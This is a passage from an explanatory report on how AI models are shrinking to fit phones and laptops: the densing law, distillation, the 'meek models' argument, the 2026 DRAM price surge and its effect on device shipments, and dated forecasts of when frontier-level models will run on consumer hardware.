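Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. The first Llama models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion that were cleaned much more carefully. In the loss formula above, more data shrinks only the second term, because the first depends only on the number of parameters. Longer training therefore brings smaller and smaller gains for a model of fixed size. Better data can do more, because it changes what the model's parameters are used for, as the experiments with junk data showed.

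New architectures have probably mattered less in recent years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that nearly all language models now use accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes predate the period the densing law covers.

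Distillation gives a small model more information per training example. In ordinary training, the model learns only which token came next in the text. A larger "teacher" model can also supply the probability of every other token, or write out worked solutions for the small model to learn from. But distillation doesn't guarantee higher density. When Xiao and colleagues compared models made by distillation or pruning (removing some of the parameters) with the larger models they came from, only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original. The team suspects the developers didn't train the others for long enough.

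Distillation also makes progress in small models depend on progress in large ones, because someone has to build the teacher model first. If frontier developers slowed down, or stopped others from training on their models' outputs, small models would lose one of their main sources of improvement.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as math or programming, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This teaches models to reason at length and check their own work. The densing law leaves out most of the benefit because it covers only base models. The benefit can be large. Qwen3.8 27B scores 17 points higher on the index with reasoning than without it.

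A small model can make up for its size by reasoning longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions of their measure should count the computation needed per answer instead of the number of parameters, though both matter on a phone or laptop.

### A small core that looks things up

The trend must end somewhere, because if the number of parameters needed for a given capability kept halving every 3.5 months for five more years, the abilities of a 27B model would fit into about 190,000 parameters. At 4.5 bits each, they would take up roughly 100 kilobytes, less than a plain list of the words in a good dictionary. Nobody knows what the minimum size is, but there are several arguments that it is well below the size of today's best models.

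Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed a small "cognitive core", a model that stores far fewer facts but can still reason, use tools, and look up missing information. In *The secret of lightness*, Sloan (2026) makes a similar case for a capable "programmatic reasoner" of about 30B parameters. Sloan points out that the known scaling laws describe only transformers, so an undiscovered architecture or training method could produce much more compact models.

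Some evidence favors this idea. The best 3B models on phones solve over 90% of competition math problems but recall few obscure facts, so they already somewhat resemble a cognitive core. A commenter on Benjamin and Lawrence's post doubts that training on very rare facts will be as profitable as training on synthetic data and checkable problems. If developers agree, they may build cognitive cores without intending to.

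The best objection is that a model won't look up information it doesn't recognize as relevant, as with the illegal clause in a rental contract. Similarly, in skilled work, an experienced programmer notices that a design will fail under heavy use because they have seen similar designs fail. A useful core would therefore need a lot of general knowledge.

A small model may have room for the knowledge that reasoning depends on, since by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates even a 3B model could store more than the English Wikipedia contains. The harder problem is training the model to learn that knowledge and ignore the rest, and no one has shown how cleanly the two can be separated.

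### The brain as a precedent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that human-level AI could run on modest hardware. In his view, a chip would need enough computation to run the brain's learning and reasoning methods, but not to simulate every neuron, so it could skip most of the biological detail. His argument is about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and would work more like a brain than like a language model.

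People learn from far less text than language models do, which gives some reason to think that current training is wasteful. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, and Llama 3 trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people also learn from sight, touch and action, but the difference is so large that better learning methods probably exist.

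Sloan raises the main objection to arguments from the brain, which is that the brain has hundreds of trillions of connections. At one byte each, 100 trillion connections would need 100,000 GB, the memory of about 3,000 gaming cards. Many connections may be redundant or serve functions such as movement, and no one knows how much information a typical one holds. Still, the brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible with very little power, but not that it is possible with little memory.

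Unlike a gaming PC, the brain also stores and processes information in the same place. An algorithm that needs few operations could therefore still run slowly on a PC if it had to read a lot of memory at every step. Even if Byrnes is right about the hardware, we can't tell from the argument when anyone will discover the algorithm.

### Will cheap models catch up because of diminishing returns?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will catch up even if the largest companies keep spending more. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on each model, with a big developer who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better algorithms ($g_a = 2.8$ times a year) and cheaper computing ($g_h = 1.4$ times). With $C_0$ as the initial compute and $g_i$ as the growth in spending, the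 gap between their losses after $t$ years is

$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

Both losses approach the same floor, because no model can predict human text perfectly. The big developer nears the floor first and has little left to gain, while the meek one keeps improving, so the gap between them grows and then shrinks. The table shows the equation's results with the paper's constants ($A = 1070$, $\alpha = 0.155$ and a starting budget of $10^{20}$ operations). Avoidable error is the loss above the floor, and the lag is how long ago the big developer's model was as good as the meek developer's is now.

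| Year | Big developer's spending per model | Gap in loss | Meek model's avoidable error, relative to the big one's | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) | 1.9 times | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 times | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 19 times | 7.2 years |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 52 times | 9.6 years |

Murray puts the peak at roughly five years in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school. The paper's own formula puts it earlier. The gap in loss nearly disappears, but over the same period the lag keeps growing and the meek model's relative error rate gets much worse. No one could spend $110 trillion on a model, so the big developer's spending growth would have to slow well before year 20, which would help the meek developer.

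Whether the meek model has caught up therefore depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, who include the original paper's authors, develop this point into the best objection to the original argument. They prove that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score, provided that more compute never lowers it. On a measure that has no limit and grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, where $C$ is the training compute, which is extremely slow. Even a measure that grows with $\log C$, as Ho and colleagues' capability scale seems to, gives the big developer an ever larger lead.

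Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to give the agent the longest possible task, and task length has no limit.

The error rate connects the two cases. If a model makes rare, independent errors, its chance of failing at a short task is roughly proportional to its avoidable loss. In year 10 of the table, the meek model would fail about seven times as often as the big one. If the big model failed at 0.1% of short tasks and the meek one at 0.7%, few people would notice the difference. But over a project of 500 such tasks, with no chance to correct mistakes, the big model would succeed 61% of the time and the meek one 3%.

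The simulation's assumption that models benefit equally from better algorithms is also doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but the paper suggests the gain could be only 20-fold at $10^{16}$ operations, a very small training run. The simulation's $1,000 model uses 10,000 times more compute than that, but far less than a frontier model, so it may well benefit less from new algorithms than the simulation assumes.

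A more basic problem for phones and laptops is that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson limit the training budget, while a device limits the size of the model. Alibaba's 27B models are small, but nothing suggests that the company trains them cheaply. For a model of fixed size, diminishing returns on spending don't lower the first term of the loss formula, which falls only when someone finds a better way to use the parameters.

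The paper also simulates a user with a fixed budget for running models, which is closer to the situation of someone with a phone. The gap closes much faster in that simulation because the researchers assume the user can afford a model each year with nine times the effective size of the previous year's. But they take that figure from falling prices, which partly reflect cheaper chips and more efficient data centers, and those don't add memory to a phone.

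The paper's own data show the same difference. On MMLU-Pro, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by parameter count instead, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The comparison by parameter count is more relevant to consumer devices, but its data end in 2025, before the strongest 27B models came out.

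## Market data on memory prices and what devices now carry

Better training can make a model more capable per byte, but how much memory a phone or laptop has depends largely on the price of DRAM, the main working memory in phones, computers and servers. DRAM prices rose several-fold between late 2025 and late 2026, mostly because of demand from AI data centers.

### Why AI data centers make phone memory expensive

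Four companies make nearly all of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 38% of the revenue, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese company CXMT 9%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Phone, PC and server memory share factory capacity, so the makers can shift production toward whoever pays most. Suppliers currently put servers first, according to *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) from the research firm TrendForce.

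AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked next to the processor. Micron estimated in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. HBM chips are larger because they need room for vertical connections, and one faulty chip can ruin a whole stack.

HBM alone doesn't explain the price rise. Its revenue nearly doubled in a year, but revenue from DDR, the standard memory in PCs and servers, grew by 500%, and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power kind in phones and thin laptops, grew by almost 400%. Counterpoint attributes much of this growth to AI agents, which run programs and searches between calls to the model. That work needs ordinary processors with ordinary memory. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes AI servers moving from one ordinary processor for every four AI chips toward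 one for each. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, each processor socket comes with 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation and as much as 125 phones with 12 GB each.

According to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*, the shortage began with older types of memory such as DDR4 and LPDDR4, which manufacturers stopped making, and server demand then spread it to all ordinary DRAM. Device makers now have trouble buying memory even at high prices. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that supply agreements and existing AI orders take up about half of the capacity for DRAM and flash storage. Sohail (2026), in *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027*, reports a forecast that AI hardware will take more than 60% of DRAM in 2027.

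OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he complained that people had taken the remark out of context.

### What an extra 8 GB costs

DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, by Counterpoint's count. Shipments, measured in bits, rose about 4% from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Many reports put the two figures side by side, although they cover different periods. TrendForce's figures give revenue growth over the same period as the shipment figure. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports $192.6 billion for the third quarter, up 24.5% from the second. With 4% more bits shipped, the average price per bit must have risen by about 20% in three months.

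That average reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* quotes a Counterpoint director who said prices were 20 to 30 cents per gigabit before the shortage. The table applies both prices to the amounts of memory in typical devices.

| Memory | Example | At 20–30 cents per gigabit | At $1.90 per gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | A mid-range phone, or an upgrade | $13–19 | $122 |
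| 12 GB | A top phone | $19–29 | $182 |
| 16 GB | An ordinary laptop | $26–38 | $243 |
| 32 GB | An RTX 5090 graphics card | $51–77 | $486 |
| 128 GB | A high-memory laptop | $205–307 | $1,946 |

These are rough chip costs, because the average mixes cheap and expensive types of memory and old and new contracts. The price of one common PC chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose even higher. It was $8.70 in October 2025, when prices had already started to rise, and $48 in September 2026. Four of them make 8 GB, so the chips for the same upgrade rose from $35 to $192. A buyer also pays for assembly and the margins of the device maker and the shop.

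Rising memory prices affect high-memory machines most. At the DDR5 price, the chips for 128 GB would cost about $3,070, compared with $560 in October 2025. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025, and the cost of its memory has probably risen by hundreds of dollars since then. The card uses a type of DRAM made for graphics, so the table gives only a rough idea of the increase.

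High prices also make compression more valuable. A 27B model at about 4.5 bits per weight needs 15 GB of memory, which would have cost $65 in DDR5 chips in October 2025 and $360 in September 2026. Shrinking the model to 3.9 GB, as PrismML did, now saves over $260 of memory per device, which might justify a lot of extra training if the model keeps enough of its ability.

### Sales forecasts for phones and PCs

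IDC has revised its forecast for phone shipments every quarter. Developing Telecoms' *IDC* (2026) gives the starting forecast, from November 2025, and the February and May figures come from IDC's own outlooks. The August figure comes from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), and the December figures come from 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

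| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | +5.5% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% | – |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% |

The August estimate for 2027 is calculated from Gangwar's report that IDC has since lowered it by 72 million phones. IDC raised its 2026 forecast in December, but most of the decline has only moved to 2027. Over the two years, IDC now expects nearly 40 million fewer phones than it did in August.

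The change for 2026 probably reflects a slightly smaller fall in third-quarter shipments than IDC had expected. In August, the firm forecast a 27.2% fall for the second half of the year. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that third-quarter shipments fell 22%, to 255.3 million phones. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports Counterpoint's preliminary estimate of a 20% fall.

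Shipments of phones' main chips are down too, by nearly 20% for 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*. A few months earlier, Counterpoint had forecast a 14% decline, with entry-level chips down over 30%. Wang (2026) adds in *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* that phone makers were by then spending more on memory than on the main chip.

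The memory shortage affects cheap phones most because memory makes up as much as 64% of the cost of lower-tier models, according to Killian (2026), *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages*. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell only about 180 million in 2027. Popal and colleagues report that sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026.

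IDC expects PC shipments to fall as well, by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that rising memory and storage costs are pushing affordable machines out of the market.

### Do new devices have less memory than in 2025?

New devices often have less memory than devices sold at the same price in 2025. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* includes an example from IDC. A phone that had 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage a year earlier might now have 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. IDC also expected noticeable memory cuts in basic PCs.

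Later evidence supports these predictions from early in the year. TrendForce found in September that buyers were switching to lower-capacity memory modules. In November, IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) listed smaller memory configurations among phone makers' responses to the shortage, along with higher prices and fewer cheap models.

The best phones, such as the iPhone 18 Pro, have mostly kept the same amount of memory after years of increases. IDC warns that the memory shortage could reverse a decade-long trend of flagship-level memory spreading to mid-range phones (Tech Newsday, *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*).

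Average memory per new phone could rise even as individual models get less, because the cheapest phones, which have the least memory, are disappearing fastest. By IDC's figures, phones under $200 made up 42% of sales in 2025 and will make up about 19% in 2027. Sales of phones priced at $200 or more would rise slightly, from 734 million to 773 million. Some of those are more expensive versions of phones that used to cost less than $200, so a higher average price or memory size wouldn't mean people can afford better phones.

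The cheapest new phones are moving in the other direction. Some makers now solder memory chips from old devices into new ones. EconoTimes' *Reballed Memory May Reach 9% of Smartphone Market in 2027* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that phones with these reused chips make up 3% to 4% of the market in 2026 and will make up 7% to 9% in 2027. Most of the available chips hold 4 GB. A phone with that much memory would struggle to run even LFM2.5-2.6B, one of the smallest good models in the phone benchmark, which takes up 2.3 GB.

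Some cheap laptops still have a useful amount of memory. In December, IDC noted that some holiday deals offered 16 GB for under $500. At the September contract price, the DDR5 chips in such a laptop would cost $384, so the manufacturer must have bought them earlier or on better terms. IDC advises people who want a cheap laptop to buy one this season, and the chip costs suggest this is good advice.

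### The device people already own

A developer who wants to reach many people has to design for the devices they already own. Most of those devices are older than the iPhone 18 Pro and have less memory, and high prices slow their replacement. IDC now expects phone makers to ship about 490 million fewer phones over 2026 and 2027 than they would have at the 2025 rate.

Most iPhones in use can't run Apple's strongest on-device model. IDC expects Apple to sell 247 million iPhones in 2027, but some new models, such as the standard iPhone 17, don't have enough memory for it either, so the share of people who can run it will grow slowly.

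The difference is probably even larger for computers. Laptops with 128 GB and graphics cards with 32 GB were expensive even before the shortage, so studies that measure the lag on an RTX 5090 show what enthusiasts, rather than most people, can run at home.

### Why the effect on local AI may be limited

The phones that are disappearing could never run a strong AI model, so their loss doesn't reduce the number of people who can run one. A phone that sold for $80 in 2025, for example, didn't have 6 GB of memory to spare. Sales of expensive phones have held up much better. In August, Popal and colleagues expected iPhone shipments to fall only 1.3% in 2026, while Android shipments fell 24.3%. They attribute this partly to interest-free financing in rich countries. Rojas reports that Apple and Samsung were the only brands to gain market share in the third quarter.

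Large companies can also absorb some of the extra cost, but results so far show that they can only absorb so much. TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) found that memory had raised the cost of the parts in Apple's new phones. Samsung's phone and network division made an operating loss in the third quarter, even though Samsung as a whole made a profit of about $80 billion, a record for a third quarter. If the world's largest memory maker loses money on its phones, other brands will find it hard to add memory without raising prices. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30% in 2027.

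Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall 6% in 2027, less than half the 12.6% drop IDC forecasts. Their forecasts for 2026 are almost identical, so they disagree about how long the shortage will keep getting worse.

New supply is coming, some of it from China. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in a year. Its revenue was about seven times higher than a year earlier. Much of the increase came from higher prices, but the company also cites higher sales volumes. Its gross margin was almost 90%, which gives it and its rivals a strong incentive to expand. But CXMT's share fell by a percentage point between the second and third quarters, and Counterpoint expects it to fall further as competitors ship more HBM.

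The memory shortage raises costs for cloud AI as well as local AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash make up 47% of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. If these estimates are right, spending on everything other than memory will fall by about 9%. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, so the 68% is now probably too high.

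Higher memory prices still favor the cloud, because many people can share a server's memory. Counterpoint expects the newest HBM to approach $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte. At that price, the weights of a model with 1,000B parameters at 4.5 bits each would need about $18,000 of memory. If the server handles 64 people at once and each uses it for an hour a day, at evenly spread times, it can serve about 1,500 people for about $12 of memory each. The 12 GB in a top phone costs about $180, serves one person, and holds a far weaker model. The server also needs memory for each user's KV cache, and real demand has peaks, but these would have to multiply the cost many times over before the server's memory cost more per person than the phone's.

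### When memory might get cheaper

Memory prices are still rising, though more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to go up another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. The firm says increases are being held back because about half of all purchases fall under long-term contracts with price caps, and because PC and phone makers can hardly afford to pay more.

TrendForce is the most optimistic of the main research firms about future memory prices. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM price rises to shrink each quarter in 2027 and stop in the second half of the year. Some cloud providers have already cut their server memory orders, though others are quickly buying the freed supply. Two days later, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would start to fall across all product types in early 2028 if growth in server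 shipments slows, as すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports. Earlier the same month, the firm had warned that price rises could speed up again in the first quarter of 2027.

IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, partly because new capacity will go to AI and servers first. Counterpoint expects prices to stay high throughout 2027 and notes that the main new factories won't start production until 2028. Memory makers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond, and Gangwar cites industry sources who expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. The makers know their construction plans best, but they also benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce and sign long contracts.

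Memory could stay expensive for years after prices start to fall. Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages* quotes an IDC manager who expected some easing from 2028 but thought a return to 2025 prices unlikely. The price of the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip would have to fall 82% from its September 2026 level to return to its October 2025 level, which would take almost five years at 30% a year. Devices could gain memory sooner if buyers accept higher prices, but a rapid return to the old trend seems unlikely.

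These dates are all uncertain because forecasts made during this shortage have been poor. In February 2026, IDC (2026) expected phone sales to grow in 2027, but it now expects them to fall by an eighth. Counterpoint once projected that revenue from all types of memory would pass $400 billion in 2026, but DRAM alone brought in around $445 billion in the first nine months. Forecasters have mostly underestimated the shortage, which is a reason to lean toward the later dates, though a sudden cut in AI spending could ease the shortage much earlier.

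TrendForce expects the supply of flash storage to exceed demand in 2027 and contract prices to fall. If flash gets cheaper while DRAM stays expensive, developers will have more reason to keep part of a model in flash, as Apple does with its 20B model, and to store facts in lookup tables or local documents instead of in the main weights.

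## Forecasts of when frontier-level models will fit on consumer devices

Most forecasters assume that device memory will stay about the same and that models will shrink to fit. Their usual target is Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model of June 2026. They expect models at that level to fit on consumer devices between the end of 2027 and late 2029, depending partly on the device.

### The dated forecasts

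Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that a single 32 GB RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, or by late 2027. Osman, who runs a company that supports local AI, meant a new and much smaller model, not a compressed version of GLM-5.2. The forecast is based on the densing law and on Osman's experience with an RTX 3090, which once ran Llama 2 and now runs Alibaba's 27B models. Osman called the date conservative. Osman had also predicted in December 2025 that one workstation card would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and says this had happened by March. Both predictions are hard to score because Osman named no benchmark for either.

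In June 2026, Pateder forecast in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that an open model at the level of Fable 5 will run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory by early 2029. Pateder extrapolates past trends in the Artificial Analysis index for different amounts of memory, puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, and assumes that laptops do not improve. The forecast dates are for equal benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real use 6 to 12 months later.

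In July 2026, the blogger solresol estimated that new abilities take 4 to 8 months to pass from frontier models to open-weight ones, another 10 to 20 months to reach gaming cards, and 12 more to reach ordinary office computers. Gaming PCs would then be 14 to 28 months behind the frontier, and office PCs would match Fable 5 around September to November 2029. The first delay comes from published estimates, but the later ones are mostly judgment. Solresol also claims to be a terrible forecaster who usually expects too little.

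A community projection gives July 2028 for Fable 5-level ability on high-end consumer hardware. This date is Fable 5's June 2026 release plus the informal 25-month laptop lag. The lag has some historical support. In *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, Willison (2024) reported running Llama 3.3 70B on a 64 GB MacBook Pro in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release.

The boldest forecasts come from social media. Hesam (2026) reposted Yuchen Jin's prediction that a gaming PC will run Fable 5-class intelligence "at decent speed" by the end of 2027. Hesam added, possibly as a joke, that a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, would run a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos by 2027.

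Some forecasts extrapolate benchmark scores instead of model sizes. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* predicts that the best model on a 128 GB MacBook Pro will score about 75 on the Artificial Analysis index by May 2027, up from 47 in May 2026, if scores keep doubling every 10.7 months. This arithmetic is wrong, because that pace would give a score of 102, and the index stops at 100. *The LLM Time Machine*, by jhammant, predicts that local models will match closed ones on every standard benchmark by April 2028, and that the closed models' advantage will move to agents and very long contexts.

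### The sceptics

Sceptics rarely give dates. *My Disappointment with Local AI* (2026) concluded in April that good models would not be within reach of typical consumers "any time soon", because small models always fall short of larger ones. Small models do fall short of larger ones released at the same time, but a small model can still match a large one from two years earlier. The point about typical consumers has held up better, because Qwen3.8 27B, which changed many people's minds in August, doesn't fit on an ordinary 16 GB laptop when quantized to 4 bits.

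Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in the newsletter Interconnects that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that the gap could widen because a company that serves its model online can train it continually on how users respond, while people who run a downloaded model on their own machines give its developer no such feedback. Lambert also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai, though he expects open developers to keep up on established benchmarks. Lambert and the optimists could both be right, since most of the optimists are forecasting benchmark scores.

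Dborin's headline in *Prediction* forecast that a frontier-level open-weight model would be released on December 3, 2026, apparently by extending a popular chart in which the gap to the frontier shrinks toward zero. But when Dborin checked 18 benchmarks, the gap was nearly constant at just under five months, and most of the narrowing was in coding. On December 3, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index, so the benchmark check was more accurate than the chart.

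### A simple model

The forecasts are easier to compare if you separate how far a model has to shrink from how fast models are shrinking. If capability density doubles, half as many bytes are enough for the same ability, so

$$\text{months needed} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{bytes needed today}}{\text{bytes available}}\right)$$

A model with 1,000B parameters needs 540 GB at 4 bits plus scale factors, or about 0.54 bytes per parameter. A 12 GB phone has room for about 4 GB of weights, so the model has to become 135 times smaller, which is $\log_2 135 \approx 7.1$ doublings of density. The table repeats the calculation for other devices, leaving 2 to 6 GB of each budget for the KV cache and overhead.

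| Device | Room for weights | Doublings needed | Months if density doubles every 3.5 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 12 GB | 4 GB | 7.1 | 25 | 42 | 85 |
| Ordinary laptop, 16 GB | 10 GB | 5.8 | 20 | 35 | 69 |
| Gaming card, 32 GB | 24 GB | 4.5 | 16 | 27 | 54 |
| High-memory laptop, 128 GB | 90 GB | 2.6 | 9 | 16 | 31 |

If the calculation starts from December 2026, a phone would match today's 1,000B model in January 2029, June 2030 or January 2034. The doubling time affects the date far more than any other input.

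The fastest column uses the densing law's pace. Models could also shrink more slowly than the slowest column assumes. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If developers split that saving evenly between smaller models and less training text, model size halves only every 16 months, and a frontier-level model would take more than nine years to fit on the phone.

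Evidence from recent releases is mixed. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking of small open-weight models, gave K2 Horizon 7B a Progress Index score of 256. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released about eight months earlier, scored 253. Going from 31B to 7B halves the parameter count 2.1 times, or once every four months or less. The 7B model would fit on a phone at 4 bits per parameter.

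At the top of the same ranking, model sizes hardly changed. Qwen3.8 27B came out in August, and by December the only models slightly ahead of it had 26B to 35B parameters. The best model of about half its size, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, was about 35 points behind. Models at this level became faster instead. Qwen4 35B A3B, one of the leaders, uses only 3B parameters per token and needs about 15 minutes per task on the main index, compared with 29 for Qwen3.8 27B. Neither comparison covers enough models or time to establish how fast density doubles, but the second shows that it doesn't double on schedule at every level of ability.

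The starting size is uncertain too. Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's size, and some open-weight models have well over 1,000B parameters. Tunguz gives 2,800B for Kimi K3. Starting from that size instead of 1,000B adds 1.5 doublings, which would take 5 months at the fastest pace and 18 at the slowest.

Heavier compression, by contrast, would shorten the wait. Going from about 4.3 bits per weight to 1-bit Bonsai's 1.125 bits saves almost two doublings at once, which would cut the wait for the phone to 18, 31 or 62 months. Developers can make this saving only once, and today's 1-bit models lose too much ability for the full reduction to apply.

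### What the memory shortage changes

Halving the memory available for weights delays the forecast date by one doubling time on any device. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a phone with room for 2 GB of weights instead of 4 GB will reach a given capability 3.5 months later, or a year later at the slowest pace. IDC expects some phones at a fixed price to go from 12 GB of memory to 8 GB. If the memory available for weights shrinks in proportion, that adds 0.6 doublings, or 2 to 7 months.

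Devices also lose the growth they would otherwise have had. Suppose the memory available to a model would have doubled every four years without the shortage. Memory and density then both help close the gap:

$$\text{months needed} = \frac{\log_2(\text{bytes needed today} / \text{bytes available})}{1/\text{density doubling time} + 1/\text{memory doubling time}}$$

For the phone, this gives 23 months if density grows as fast as the densing law predicts, 38 at the middle pace and 68 at the slowest. With memory frozen, the figures were 25, 42 and 85, so the freeze adds about 2, 5 and 17 months.

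A forecast for an RTX 5090 can come true on time even if the shortage means fewer people can afford the card, since the formula does not account for affordability.

### What each forecast requires

The formula also gives the density doubling time each forecast requires, which is the time the forecaster allows divided by the number of doublings. The table uses GLM-5.2's actual size for Osman's forecast and the 1,000B model for the others.

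| Forecast | Device assumed | Months allowed | Doublings needed | Required doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, reposted by Hesam | 32 GB card | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 months |
| Osman | 32 GB card | 18 | 4.1 | 4.4 months |
| solresol, gaming PCs | 32 GB card | 14–28 | 4.5 | 3.1–6.2 months |
| Community projection | 32 GB card | 25 | 4.5 | 5.6 months |
| Pateder | 16 GB laptop | 31 | 5.8 | 5.4 months |
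| solresol, office PCs | 16 GB laptop | 39 | 5.8 | 6.8 months |

All of these forecasts require density to double in under seven months, so none would come true if it doubled every 12 months. If Fable 5 were as large as 5,000B parameters, density would have to double every 3.8 months to meet Pateder's date, which is close to the rate in the densing law.

Osman's forecast came true on one index more than a year early, when Qwen3.8 27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 in August. Tunguz gave the Qwen model 25 everyday tasks, such as researching startups and summarizing articles. A judge model rated its answers as highly as those of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger cloud model, but Qwen, running locally, took 7.2 seconds per answer, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepSeek.

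Qwen3.8 27B has not caught up with GLM-5.2 on stored facts. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2*, the larger model answers 21% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and avoids a wrong answer on 74% of the rest, so its right answers slightly outnumber its wrong ones. Qwen3.8 27B has a net score of −6. In *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, anana_ notes that it recalls slightly less than its predecessor. Other users in that discussion disagree about whether the score of 52 reflects how well the model does real work. One tried it on a software project similar to their own and found the score believable, while another thought it was much weaker than other models with similar scores.

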